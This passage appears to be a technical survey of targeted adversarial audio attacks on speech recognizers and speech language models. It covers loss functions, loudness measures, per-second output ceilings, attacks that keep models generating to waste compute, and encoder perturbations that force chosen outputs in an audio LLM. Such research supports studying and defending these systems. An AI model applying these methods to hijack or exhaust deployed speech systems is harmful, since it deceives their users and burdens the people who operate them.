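# Capacity and cost limits of targeted transcription attacks on speech models

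## How speech becomes text, and how an attack on it is measured

A targeted transcription attack adds a small computed sound to a recording so that a speech recognizer writes out a text the attacker chose. Someone who plays the altered file still hears the original speech or music, perhaps with faint noise, but the transcript is unrelated to it. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, showed that this works for arbitrary sentences against Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech, a neural speech recognizer. The best earlier targeted attack could produce only phrases that sounded much like the original.

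The attack is "white-box", meaning the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute which way to change each number in the audio file to make the chosen text more likely. The attack still has limits. Each second of audio can produce only a limited amount of text, the added sound must reach a certain loudness, the computation takes time, and saving the result as an ordinary file rounds its values. The classic figures for these limits come from that 2018 paper and are easy to misread without knowing roughly how a recognizer turns sound into letters.

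### From samples to letters

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples. DeepSpeech takes 16,000 samples per second, each a signed 16-bit integer (a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767). A preprocessing step divides the waveform into 50 frames per second, so each frame covers 20 milliseconds, or 320 samples. It then describes each frame by how its energy is spread across frequencies. A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one frame to the next, turns each frame into 28 probabilities: one for each letter from a to z, one for the space, and one for a special "blank" symbol.

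DeepSpeech still has to turn fifty lists of probabilities per second into a transcript, and the training recordings don't mark which letter belongs to which frame. It uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC) for this. The rule is to take one symbol per frame, merge neighbouring repeats, and then delete the blanks. *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) explains it at length.

Over five frames, the sequence b, b, e, blank, e reduces to "bee". The sequence b, b, e, e, e reduces to "be", because consecutive e's merge into one unless a blank separates them.

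A sequence that reduces to a given text is called an alignment of that text, and a text usually has many. "Bee" has seven alignments in five frames, one in four frames (b, e, blank, e) and none in three. This minimum number of frames sets the ceiling on characters per second. An alignment's probability is the product of its symbols' probabilities at each frame, and the text's probability is the sum of its alignments' probabilities. Adding these one by one is impractical, since Hannun counts almost 10<sup>40</sup> alignments for a text of 50 characters without doubled letters in 100 frames. Dynamic programming computes the same sum quickly by combining partial alignments that have reached the same point in the text at the same frame.

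The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that total probability. It is close to zero when the model gives the text a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Training uses the gradient of this loss to adjust the model's parameters, while the attack keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient to change the audio.

To produce a transcript, the system still has to search for a likely text. Greedy decoding takes the likeliest symbol in each frame and reduces the result. Beam-search decoding keeps many candidate texts at once and adds up the probabilities of the alignments that lead to each, often with a separate language model to favour plausible wording. The two methods can give different transcripts. In Hannun's three-frame example, the likeliest single alignment is b, b, b, so greedy decoding gives "b". But two alignments that both reduce to "a" have a higher combined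 probability, so "a" is the better answer. Perturbations that Carlini and Wagner tuned to the greedy decoder often produced something near the target under beam search, but not the target itself.

### Transducers and token-by-token decoders

CTC assumes that, given the audio, each frame's symbol is independent of the others, and it allows each frame to contribute at most one character. Graves (2012), in *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, removed both restrictions with a design called the transducer. A second network, the prediction network, takes the text so far as input, and the model combines its output with that of the audio network before choosing the next symbol. The blank now moves the model on to the next frame, and the model can keep adding symbols until it outputs one. A single frame may therefore yield several symbols, as *Massive End-to-end Models for Short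 Search Queries* (2023) notes, and the output can be longer than the input.

Whisper, the recognizer that OpenAI released in 2022, writes its transcript one token at a time instead of producing an output for each frame of audio. A token is a piece of text that may be a letter, part of a word or a whole word. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that Whisper resamples all audio to 16,000 samples per second, works on 30-second segments, and measures 80 frequency bands in 25-millisecond windows, one every 10 milliseconds. An early layer halves the number of time steps to 1,500 for a full segment, or one every 20 milliseconds, as in DeepSpeech. An encoder processes all of these steps together, and a decoder then generates each token based on the entire segment and the tokens before it. The decoder stops when it produces an end-of-text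 token, and it has another special token for segments that contain no speech.

Whisper does not tie its tokens to particular audio frames, so the CTC loss does not apply. Attacks usually use cross-entropy instead, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each target token, averaged over the tokens.

DeepSpeech, a CTC model from 2018, is old, but its output scheme remains common where speed matters, though less so at the top of the accuracy rankings. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a public comparison that covered 74 open models by 27 March 2026. Of these, 32 have transformer decoders like Whisper's, 12 use a large language model as the decoder, 26 use CTC and 8 are transducers (a few hybrids count twice). The most accurate models write token by token, and the best CTC model ranked only 34th among all 86 systems, open and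 closed. CTC models can be much faster, however. NVIDIA's Parakeet CTC 1.1B transcribed 2,730 seconds of audio per second of computing, against 146 for Whisper Large v3 on the same hardware.

### The attack as an optimization problem

Call the original recording x, the added sound δ and the target text t. Ideally the attacker would find the quietest δ for which the transcript of x + δ is exactly t, with every sample still inside the 16-bit range. Gradient methods can't work on that directly. "The transcript is exactly t" is either true or false, and a false answer gives no hint about which way to move. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced the condition with a loss:

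minimize ‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

The first term is the energy of the perturbation δ. The second, ℓ, is the CTC loss toward the target, and the constant c sets its weight relative to the energy term. The cap τ limits the peak of δ relative to the peak of x. The objective penalizes energy instead of the peak because minimizing the peak directly tended to make the optimizer oscillate around a solution without settling.

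The attacker starts with a loose cap on the perturbation and uses gradient descent to adjust the whole recording at once. The gradient passes back through the network and the preprocessing to each sample. Once a perturbation works, the attacker lowers the cap and resumes from there, until the optimizer finds no further solution. Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 5,000 steps.

Later attacks keep this scheme and vary the details. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, applied it to Whisper and multiplied the cap by 0.7 after each success, lowering it by about 3.1 decibels each time. *WaveGuard* (2021) uses a factor of 0.8, or 1.9 decibels. Olivier and Raj traced the unmodified attack's trouble with Whisper to the first token, which was unusually hard to push toward the target, and found that doubling its weight in the loss helped. The objective has hardly changed.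 Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, use nearly the same one, with a limit on the absolute peak of δ, and run the attack for 4,000 steps per recording against four kinds of recognizer, including Whisper.

A distortion figure obtained this way is an upper bound, because it comes from one optimizer with one loss and one schedule, and a quieter perturbation may exist. The 2018 paper contains good evidence of this. The CTC loss keeps falling as a letter becomes more certain, even when the decoder already outputs that letter. Carlini and Wagner took a finished attack, fixed its alignment, and ran a second stage with a loss that falls to zero in any frame where the target symbol is already the most likely. They also gave each character its own weight c, since some letters are harder to force than others. The mean distortion on the same model fell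 from −31 to −38 decibels, though the gain held only for greedy decoding.

### How loud the added sound is

Decibels here always express a ratio between the perturbation and the source. Relative distortion compares peaks:

dBₓ(δ) = 20 · log₁₀ (max |δ| / max |x|)

Carlini and Wagner print the formula without the absolute values, but *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) includes them. The perturbation is quieter than the source, so its relative level in decibels is negative, and a more negative value means a quieter perturbation. Dividing the value by 20 and raising 10 to that power gives the amplitude ratio. A difference of 20 decibels is a factor of ten in amplitude, and 6 decibels is about a factor of two.

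| Relative distortion | Peak of δ, as a share of the source's peak | Peak of δ if the source peaks at 10,000 | DeepSpeech result from 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −18 dB | 12.6% | 1,259 | mean when forcing 50 characters per second |
| −31 dB | 2.8% | 282 | mean for ordinary sentences, CTC loss |
| −38 dB | 1.3% | 126 | mean for ordinary sentences, greedy decoding only |
| −45 dB | 0.56% | 56 | level below which any phrase could become silence |

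The other common measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares energy over the whole recording:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀ (‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂)

Here ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared samples. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. At 40 dB the perturbation's root-mean-square level is 1% of the source's, and at 35 dB it is 1.8%. Some papers prefer the segmental SNR, which averages the SNR in decibels over short stretches of audio. It tracks human hearing somewhat better.

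Distortion figures from different papers can have opposite signs. *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech* (Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer, 2024) reports peak distortion under the same symbol as the DeepSpeech paper but subtracts in the opposite order, so −31 dB in the DeepSpeech paper would be +31 dB in theirs.

A peak figure can't be converted into an energy figure without the audio, whereas changing its sign convention only requires flipping the sign. Pizzi and colleagues measured the same perturbations both ways, averaging over 300 attacks per model, and the gap between the two measures differed by model. For their CTC-based wav2vec model, the peak measure was 35.41 dB and the segmental SNR was 18.54 dB, a gap of about 17 dB. For their Transformer, the figures were 56.26 and 28.89 dB, a gap of about 27 dB.

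Relative distortion compares peaks, each of which is a single sample, while SNR compares average levels. Speech has pauses and a few loud moments, so its average level is far below its peak, whereas this kind of attack spreads its noise fairly evenly over the recording. If the source averages 20 dB below its own peak and the perturbation only 5 dB below its own, a relative distortion of −31 dB corresponds to an SNR of 16 dB, which looks much worse even though the sound is the same. Segmental SNR tends to be even lower, because the quiet stretches of speech pull the average down.

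The literature mixes the two measures. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, restate the 2018 result as "SNRs between 30 and 40dB". That range fits the means of −31 and −38 dB, but those were peak figures. Their later Whisper attacks, at 26.6 to 41.3 dB depending on the model, are reported as energy ratios. Comparing these with DeepSpeech's −38 dB doesn't show that Whisper takes about the same amount of noise, because the figures measure different quantities.

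Papers also give absolute caps on the perturbation's peak, which must be put on the same scale to be compared. The attacks in *WaveGuard* start from a cap of 500 on the 16-bit integer scale. Olivier and Raj start from 0.1 on a scale where full volume is 1, which is about 3,277 on the 16-bit scale. Judging how loud the perturbation is relative to the speech also requires knowing how loud the speech was.

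### When an attack counts as successful

Carlini and Wagner count an attack as successful only if the transcript matches the target exactly, with no misspellings or extra characters. Most later work on targeted attacks uses the same measure, under names such as "success rate" or "sentence-level accuracy".

Error rates are less strict. The word error rate (WER) is the number of words one would have to substitute, delete or insert to turn the transcript into the reference text, divided by the number of words in the reference. The character error rate does the same with characters. Either rate can exceed 100% if the transcript is longer than the reference. For a targeted attack, the reference is the target text, and the attacker wants a low rate. For an attack meant only to spoil the transcript, the reference is what the speaker really said, and the attacker wants a high rate. Papers that report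 both kinds of attack may show error rates with both meanings in one table.

Exact match is a strict standard even for unaltered speech. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) tested Lingvo, a recognizer that writes its transcript step by step, on 1,000 clean recordings. Its word error rate was 4.47%, but it transcribed only 58.6% of the sentences perfectly. Their attack made it output all 1,000 chosen sentences without an error. Error rates are still useful when an attack falls short, because they distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) therefore report the edit distance to the target in characters alongside a success rate that counts only perfect transcripts.

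Text normalization and the limit on an attack's loudness can both change the success rate, even if the attack stays the same. Whisper writes capitals and punctuation, and Radford and colleagues remove such differences before they compute error rates, which cut the word error rate by up to half on several datasets. An exact match is easier to achieve after normalization than character for character. Olivier and Raj write that they accept only attacks with an SNR above 30 dB, but they report averages of 29.5 and 26.6 dB for successful attacks on the two largest multilingual Whisper models. The success rates for those models, 64.7% and 82.4%, seem to include louder attacks than the stated rule allows.

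All the DeepSpeech and Whisper figures above come from attacks that give the altered file directly to the model, which is easier for the attacker than playing it through a loudspeaker to a microphone. Carlini and Wagner's examples stopped working when they were played aloud and re-recorded, and in Qin and colleagues' simulated rooms both the 2018 attack and their own quieter version of it succeeded 0% of the time. Over-the-air attacks do exist, and *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) describes testing them just as strictly, by playing each one ten times through a small portable speaker, recording it with a laptop's microphone, and counting only perfect transcripts. Such an attack has to withstand echoes, background noise and distortion from the speaker, and Qin and colleagues found that making it robust to these conditions made the perturbation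 much easier to hear.

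## How many characters a second of audio can be made to produce

DeepSpeech produces 50 frames for each second of audio, and under the CTC rules each frame adds at most one character to the transcript, so no perturbation, however loud, can produce more than 50 characters per second. Carlini and Wagner reached that maximum in 2018, though doing so took much louder perturbations than producing ordinary sentences did. Most newer recognizers have a different limit because they use longer frames, output several letters at a time, or don't align their text with frames.

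### How many frames a text needs

The full 50 characters per second is possible only for text without doubled letters, which need a blank between them. Take a text of L characters, and let r be the number of characters that are the same as the one just before. The text then needs

frames ≥ L + r

and L + r frames are always enough, since one can write a character in each frame and put a single blank inside each double letter. "Hello" has L = 5 and r = 1, so it needs six frames (h, e, l, blank, l, o), or 120 milliseconds. The worst case is one letter over and over. "Aaaa" needs seven frames for four characters, and long runs of this kind can't get much past 25 characters per second.

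Carlini and Wagner showed a realistic long target in a 2018 talk. DeepSpeech transcribed the original clip as "most of them were staring quietly at the big table" and the attacked clip as the opening of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, from "it was the best of times" to "incredulity". Without punctuation, which DeepSpeech can't write, that passage has 164 characters including spaces. Its only doubled letters, the "oo" and "ss" in "foolishness", add two frames, so it needs 166 frames, or 3.32 seconds. A three-second clip has only 150 frames and cannot produce the whole passage.

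People read aloud far more slowly than this. The transcripts of LibriSpeech-100, a standard collection of 100 hours of read English, contain 5,298,301 characters according to *A Calculus-Based Framework for Determining Vocabulary Size in End-to-End ASR* (2026). That is 14.7 characters per second, or about 3.4 DeepSpeech frames per character. At that pace, the Dickens passage would take about 11 seconds to read, and the 50-character sentence in the original clip would take 3.4 seconds. The slides don't give the clip's length, but if its speaker kept to an average pace, the demonstration ran very close to the ceiling.

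The 2018 paper's main result, a 100% success rate, applies only to target texts that fit into a clip's frames. Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded sentences, and gave each clip ten wrong transcriptions as targets. They chose these at random from the targets that were theoretically possible for the clip, which for DeepSpeech excludes any text that needs more frames than the clip has.

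### The full-rate attack

When a clip has exactly L + r frames, the target has only one alignment. One spare frame raises the number to 2L + 1, because the model can hold any of the L characters for one more frame or add a blank in any of the L + 1 places before, between and after them. For the Dickens passage, that means one alignment in 166 frames and 329 in 167. In a clip of ordinary length the number is vastly larger, so the optimizer can put each letter where the audio is already closest to producing it, which it cannot do at full rate.

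The lack of choice does make the attack simpler. At full rate, with no doubled letters, the alignment is just the text itself, one character per frame, so Carlini and Wagner could skip the first stage of their two-stage attack and apply the per-frame loss from the start:

loss = Σᵢ max(0, bᵢ − aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the model's probability for the target character in frame i, and bᵢ is its highest probability for any other symbol in that frame. (The paper prints the two terms the other way round, which would penalize success, but its description makes the intended order clear.)

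The attack worked, with a mean distortion of −18 dB. The closest comparison is the −38 dB for ordinary sentences, since both results come from the per-frame loss. The 20 dB difference means the peak is ten times as high. It is about 4.5 times as high as in the plain CTC attack, which had a distortion of −31 dB. Some of the increase comes from forcing more characters, an effect the next section covers. Some of it probably comes from the pace, because DeepSpeech was trained on speech in which a new letter arrives every three or four frames, and here it has to switch to a new letter in every frame.

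This is thin evidence for such a widely quoted number. Carlini and Wagner describe the experiment in three short paragraphs and don't report the sample size, how many attempts failed, how much the distortion varied, or whether the targets were English sentences or arbitrary letters. That variation matters because 95% of their ordinary CTC attacks had distortion between −15 and −45 dB, so −18 dB would not be unusual for a single ordinary sentence. They also don't say which decoder they used. Their other results with the per-frame loss held only for greedy decoding, and the same is probably true here. A beam search with a language model would be more likely to reject a string of letters arriving at more than three times the speed of speech.

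The experiment shows that an attack can make DeepSpeech produce characters at its maximum rate for at least some texts and clips, but it gives only a rough idea of what this requires.

### Bits of sound and bits of text

The audio itself could probably carry far more than 50 characters per second. DeepSpeech's alphabet has 27 characters, counting the space. At 50 characters per second, a character can't equal the one before it, which leaves 26 choices, or 4.7 bits per character and 235 bits per second. The waveform has 16,000 samples of 16 bits each per second, or 256,000 bits, nearly 1,100 times as much.

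The attacker can't use all of that, since the perturbation has to stay quiet. Even so, if the source peaks at 10,000, a cap of −38 dB leaves each sample of the perturbation 253 possible values, or about 8 bits, which adds up to 128,000 bits per second. A cap of −18 dB leaves 2,519 values, or 11.3 bits, and 181,000 bits per second. Either cap leaves room for hundreds of times more text than DeepSpeech can output, so capacity can't explain why the perturbation is louder at full rate. Most likely, the extra loudness is needed to change the network's output in every frame.

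Counting possible waveforms doesn't show that the network can tell them apart, of course. The preprocessing throws away much of the detail by reducing each frame to a short description of its energy at different frequencies. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much of the input an attacker really needs, in text models. Fort altered the activations (the internal vectors of numbers that a language model computes from its input) for the first few tokens of a text, and looked for alterations that made the model continue with an exact sequence of chosen tokens. The longest sequence that worked grew in proportion to the number of tokens whose activations Fort controlled:

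t_max = κ · a

where a is the number of controlled tokens and κ is a constant for each model. Changing the activations of one token could fix around 100 tokens of output. In bits, the attacker needed to control about 16 to 25 bits of input for each bit of output, and this ratio held steady across models from 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

If DeepSpeech's waveform were as usable as those activations, its 256,000 bits per second would determine about 10,000 bits of text per second at a ratio of 25 to one, more than 40 times what the output format allows. This estimate can't be taken literally, because activations enter the network directly while a waveform is preprocessed first, and because Fort's condition for success doesn't limit the size of the alteration. Still, the margin is wide enough that the frame rate, rather than the audio itself, looks like the binding limit in DeepSpeech.

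Ordinary speech conveys about 35 to 40 bits per second, at around six syllables per second, according to *Professional or Amateur?*. The full-rate attack's 235 bits per second is about six times that, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The speech figure accounts for how predictable syllables are, whereas the attack figure treats every string of letters as equally likely. English sentences at 50 characters per second would carry far less than 235 bits.

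### Longer frames and larger tokens

Recognizers since DeepSpeech have moved to longer frames, mainly to save computation. The Conformer, a widely used design for the audio network, combines measurements taken every 10 milliseconds into 40-millisecond frames. *Fast Conformer with Linearly Scalable Attention for Efficient Speech Recognition* (Rekesh, Koluguri and colleagues, 2023) doubled the frame length to 80 milliseconds and used convolutions that need less computation. Together, these changes made the audio network 2.8 times as fast at about the same accuracy. *Beyond the Utterance* (2026) trains CTC models with 80-millisecond frames on recordings of up to 70 minutes, and finds that the longer frames roughly halve the time for each pass through the training data.

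A CTC model can output at most 25 symbols per second with 40-millisecond frames and 12.5 with 80-millisecond frames. If each symbol were a single character, 12.5 per second would be too few even for normal speech, which averaged 14.7 characters per second in LibriSpeech-100. Rekesh and colleagues found that with 80-millisecond frames and single characters, most of the LibriSpeech training recordings had too few frames for their own transcripts. They switched to subword tokens, frequent letter sequences that the model outputs as one symbol, with vocabularies of 128 to 1,024 tokens.

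The DeepSpeech condition still applies, but L now counts tokens and r counts tokens identical to the one before. If a vocabulary contains "hel" and "lo", then "hello" needs only two frames and no blank. With 80-millisecond frames, that takes 160 milliseconds, compared with 120 for DeepSpeech to produce the word letter by letter. To match DeepSpeech's 50 characters per second, the target's tokens must average two characters with 40-millisecond frames and four with 80-millisecond frames.

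With the newer format, the maximum number of characters per second depends on the text. A target made of common words can use long tokens. A password, an unfamiliar name or an odd web address breaks into short tokens, in the worst case single letters, and a model with 80-millisecond frames can output at most 12.5 of those per second. In that case, an attacker can produce only a quarter as many characters per second as with DeepSpeech. This reduction is a side effect of a change that Rekesh and colleagues made for speed.

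### Formats that allow several tokens per frame

Transducers do not have this limit, because Graves's design allows any number of tokens per frame. In practice, programmers set a cap, because a decoder would never leave a frame if the model never output the blank. One transducer decoder on Searchfox, a site for browsing code, limits the number of symbols per frame. According to its source code, the default in NeMo, NVIDIA's speech toolkit, is 10. The beam search for transducers in PyTorch's audio library allows 100 tokens per time step by default.

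With 80-millisecond frames, a cap of 10 tokens per frame allows 125 tokens per second, and a cap of 100 allows 1,250. Normal speech has about 1.2 characters per 80 milliseconds, so a transducer's training data will almost never contain ten tokens in one frame. No published attack appears to have tested whether a quiet perturbation could make a transducer produce that many.

Some current transducers also predict how long each token lasts. One is Parakeet TDT 0.6B, which *Accelerating Token-and-Duration Transducer ASR Inference* (2026) describes in production use. Its frames are 80 milliseconds long. *Longer is (Not Necessarily) Stronger* (2024) explains that the model uses the predicted duration to skip several frames at once, which speeds up decoding. Skipped frames produce no text, so an attacker who wants a dense transcript would also have to make the model predict short durations. This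 extra requirement doesn't lower the theoretical maximum if the model allows a duration of zero.

Whisper limits output per window instead of per frame. Its decoder has 448 positions, according to Hugging Face's *Whisper* documentation, and these must also hold the start markers and any earlier text the user supplies as context. Mintlify's *DecodingOptions* page says that by default Whisper writes at most half that many tokens, 224, for each 30-second segment, or about 7.5 tokens per second over a full segment. Reading aloud at a normal pace produces about 80 words, or 440 characters, in 30 seconds, so transcripts of ordinary speech rarely come near the cap.

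Whisper pads every clip to 30 seconds before transcribing it, and its cap of 224 tokens is the same however much of that is padding. A ten-second clip can therefore yield up to 22.4 tokens per second of real audio, and a one-second clip up to 224. The Dickens passage has 36 words, nearly all of them common, and would probably take about 40 tokens. Whisper's format would allow it in a clip of any length, but DeepSpeech needs at least 3.32 seconds of audio to produce it.

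The table compares these ceilings. The column for four letters per token is illustrative, since the real average depends on the vocabulary and the text.

| Output format | Tokens per second | Characters per second, one letter per token | Characters per second, four letters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC, 20 ms frames, single letters (DeepSpeech) | 50 | 50 | not possible |
| CTC, 40 ms frames, subwords | 25 | 25 | 100 |
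| CTC, 80 ms frames, subwords | 12.5 | 12.5 | 50 |
| Transducer, 80 ms frames, at most 10 tokens per frame | 125 | 125 | 500 |
| Whisper, default cap, full 30-second segment | 7.5 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Whisper, default cap, one-second clip | 224 | 224 | 896 |

The DeepSpeech row is the only one whose ceiling an attack has reached with chosen text. Olivier and Raj made Whisper output chosen sentences, but nobody seems to have published an attack that fills its 224 tokens with chosen text, let alone in a one-second clip.

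There is good evidence that token-by-token decoders can write more tokens than there are frames, even without an attack. Rekesh and colleagues trained one to turn spoken commands into structured descriptions of each request, including its type and details. These descriptions averaged about 2.2 tokens per 80-millisecond frame, or nearly 28 tokens per second. The decoder wrote them accurately, but much of their length is a fixed format that the decoder can produce without the audio.

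### Transcripts that run on

Several attacks have forced such decoders to produce very long outputs in order to waste computing resources, regardless of what the text says. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey of attacks of this kind, describes how the time and energy for a transcript grow roughly in proportion to its length, because each token requires another run of the decoder.

Haque, Shah and colleagues built an attack of this kind for speech recognizers in *SlothSpeech* (2023). Their loss lowers the score of the end-of-text token at every step. At the final step, where the model would normally stop, it also raises the score of the second-ranked token. They ran 100 optimization steps per recording. The attack does not apply to CTC models, because the number of frames fixes how much computation they do.

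The attack lengthened Speech2Text's output far more than Whisper's. On LibriSpeech recordings, it raised the average output of Speech2Text, a recognizer from Meta's fairseq toolkit, from 22 tokens to 1,001, the cap Haque and colleagues had set. Processing time per recording rose from about 0.2 to 8.7 seconds. Whisper's average rose only from 23 tokens to 43. Across the three datasets, its average under attack stayed between 32 and 43 tokens, although one recording produced 441, close to the limit of 448 positions in Whisper's decoder.

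Part of the Speech2Text result reflects the model more than the attack. The model's output reached the 1,001-token cap on at least one unaltered recording and on one with plain random noise. Because the model sometimes fails to stop by itself, an attack can easily make it produce long output. Whisper's modest averages are probably the better guide to a well-trained recognizer.

Newer work attacks speech language models, which answer spoken input, often aloud, instead of transcribing it. In *Never Stop Speaking*, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) attacked three of these models, with responses capped at 1,024 tokens. Average responses grew from about 200 tokens to over 900 in all three, and 83% to 87% of the altered recordings produced responses that reached the cap.

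Cheng and colleagues had to turn the length of a response into something that gradient descent can increase. If pₜ is the probability that the model stops at step t, provided it has got that far, the expected length is

E[length] = Σₜ t · pₜ · (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₜ₋₁)

Each term in the expected length multiplies a length t by the probability of stopping exactly there. The expected length changes smoothly with the audio, unlike the actual length, which jumps between whole numbers. If the stopping probability were the same at every step, the expected length would be about 1/p, so going from 200 tokens to 1,000 would mean lowering p from 0.5% to 0.1%. The full loss also includes a term that directly penalizes the end token, more heavily at later steps. Removing that term lowered the success rate in one comparison from 84% to 12%.

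Cheng and colleagues used tiny perturbations, with the peak capped at 0.0001. If full volume is 1, as is usual, that is about 3 on the 16-bit integer scale. For a source that peaks at 10,000, it would be roughly −70 dB, against −18 dB for the full-rate attack on DeepSpeech. The models gave much the same answer as before and then kept producing tokens, most of which were near-silent audio. An attacker can keep a model going by repeatedly suppressing one token, but to choose the text, the attacker has to make a particular token score higher than every other at each step. These long outputs show that the format permits such lengths and that stopping is fragile, but not that an attacker could fill the same length with chosen words.

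### Chosen text in speech language models

Attackers can choose what a speech language model writes, at least in some settings. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) targeted Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, in which an audio encoder passes vectors to a language model. Using only the encoder, they computed a single perturbation that works across recordings and speakers and led the language model to produce outputs they had specified. They report high success rates and little audible distortion. No one seems to have tested yet how much chosen text a second of audio can make a speech language model produce.

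The nearest evidence comes from text models again. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, asked how much text a language model can reproduce from a single input vector. They kept the model fixed and optimized the vector separately for each text, much as an attacker optimizes a perturbation. Their upper limit comes from counting bits:

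tokens ≤ (d · b) / log₂ V

where d is the number of values in the vector, b the bits per value and V the size of the vocabulary. Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, has vectors of 4,096 values. At 16 bits each, the formula allows about 3,860 tokens. The longest passages that the model reproduced had 1,568.

Kuratov and colleagues measured that figure under easier conditions than an attacker faces. They required only 99% of the tokens to be right, and they checked each token with the correct preceding text in place. Exact-match success, the standard for transcription attacks, is stricter on both counts. They could also set the vector to any value, whereas an attacker with a microphone recording controls the vectors only through the audio encoder and has to stay close to the original sound.

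The vector's capacity depended more on how much information the text contained than on its length. The model reproduced 1,568 tokens of passages from books, but only 792 tokens of words drawn at random. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty by a similar amount in both cases, about 4,900 and 4,500 bits, because the model could predict much of the ordinary prose without it. That is around 14 bits of vector for each bit of text, not far from Fort's 16 to 25.

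If speech models with strong language decoders behave the same way, a single limit in characters per second won't describe them well. In DeepSpeech with greedy decoding, the Dickens passage needs 166 frames, and so does any other text with the same number of characters and doubled letters, however strange. With a decoder trained on Dickens, the perturbation would probably only need to produce the start of the passage, and the decoder could supply much of the rest. A string of 164 random letters would have to come almost entirely from the perturbation.

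## How distortion grows with the length of the target

Even when a text fits into a clip's frames, the attacker must add noise to make the model transcribe it, and a longer text generally requires more. The usual figure for DeepSpeech, about 0.1 dB of extra distortion per character, comes from a single sentence in the 2018 paper. Later experiments support the claim that distortion grows with length better than they support that figure.

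### The main test on DeepSpeech

All 1,000 attacks in Carlini and Wagner's main test succeeded. The mean distortion was −31 dB, and 95% of the attacks fell between −15 and −45 dB, a 32-fold range in the perturbation's peak relative to the source.

Each extra character in the target added about 0.1 dB of distortion. Because decibels are logarithmic, each character multiplies the distortion's peak amplitude, raising it by about 1.2%. Sixty extra characters double the peak, and 200 multiply it by ten.

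Target length has a small effect among ordinary sentences. If the distortions are roughly normally distributed, a 95% range of 30 dB implies a standard deviation of 7 to 8 dB, whereas 20 more characters add only 2 dB. Most of the variation between attacks must come from something else, such as the recording or the particular letters in the target.

Longer source recordings made a given target easier to produce, for reasons covered in the next section. Carlini and Wagner report that this effect and the added difficulty of longer targets roughly cancelled, though they couldn't show it with statistical significance. If the effects do cancel, distortion depends mainly on the number of characters per second. Forcing 100 characters into an eight-second clip would then take about as much distortion as forcing 50 into a four-second clip.

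The paper gives no fitted line, margin of error or range of target lengths for the 0.1 dB figure, which is a rule of thumb for sentences of ordinary length.

### Why the −38 dB result needs a greedy decoder

Carlini and Wagner reduced mean distortion to −38 dB with a per-frame loss. This loss lets the optimizer stop raising the target symbol's score in a frame once it is the highest, even by a small margin, which is enough for a greedy decoder.

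A narrow lead for the target letter in a frame offers little protection under beam search. Suppose the target letter has a probability of 0.51 and a rival letter 0.49. Swapping in the rival letter in that frame makes the alignment only 4% less likely. A language model that assigns a slightly higher probability to the rival wording can easily make up that difference, and so can a few other alignments that reduce to the rival text. A long target has many such frames, and a single wrong letter prevents an exact match.

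The CTC loss keeps widening these leads, which helps beam search produce the target transcript but adds distortion. This explains part of the 7 dB difference between the two means, which is a factor of 2.2 in the perturbation's peak.

### Checking the rule against the full-rate attack

The attack that forced 50 characters per second, with a mean distortion of −18 dB, allows a rough check of the 0.1 dB rule on targets much longer than ordinary sentences. Carlini and Wagner don't say how long those clips were, so this check assumes a five-second clip and an ordinary target of 60 characters. At the full rate, the clip yields 250 characters, 190 more than the ordinary target, so the rule adds 19 dB. The predicted distortion is then −12 dB starting from the CTC mean and −19 dB from the per-frame mean.

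The −19 dB is the fairer comparison, since the full-rate attack also used the per-frame loss. It is within 1 dB of the measurement, but the match depends on the assumed clip length:

| Assumed clip length | Characters at full rate | Added to a 60-character target | Predicted from −31 dB | Predicted from −38 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 200 | 14 dB | −17 dB | −24 dB |
| 5 seconds | 250 | 19 dB | −12 dB | −19 dB |
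| 6 seconds | 300 | 24 dB | −7 dB | −14 dB |

The 20 dB increase from −38 to −18 dB works out to 0.14 dB per character for a four-second clip, 0.11 for five seconds and 0.08 for six, so the rule is at least the right order of magnitude over this range. A slope of 0.3 dB per character would put the five-second attack at +19 dB, with a perturbation about nine times the amplitude of the speech.

The full-rate attack is only one data point, so it can't show whether distortion rises evenly with the length of the target. Distortion could climb quickly at first and then level off, or stay low until the text gets close to the frame limit.

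### Phones per second in Kaldi

Two studies of Kaldi, an open-source speech recognition toolkit, varied the density of the target directly. Kaldi's neural network estimates which speech sound, or phone, each frame belongs to. Kaldi then searches possible pronunciations and word sequences for the most likely text. The natural measure of density for such a system is the phone rate, the number of phones in the target text per second of audio.

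Phone counts convert only roughly to character counts. One of the studies used the target "send secret financial report", which has 28 characters and about 24 phones. At that ratio, the LibriSpeech reading pace of 14.7 characters per second is about 12.6 phones per second, and DeepSpeech's ceiling of 50 characters per second is about 43 phones per second.

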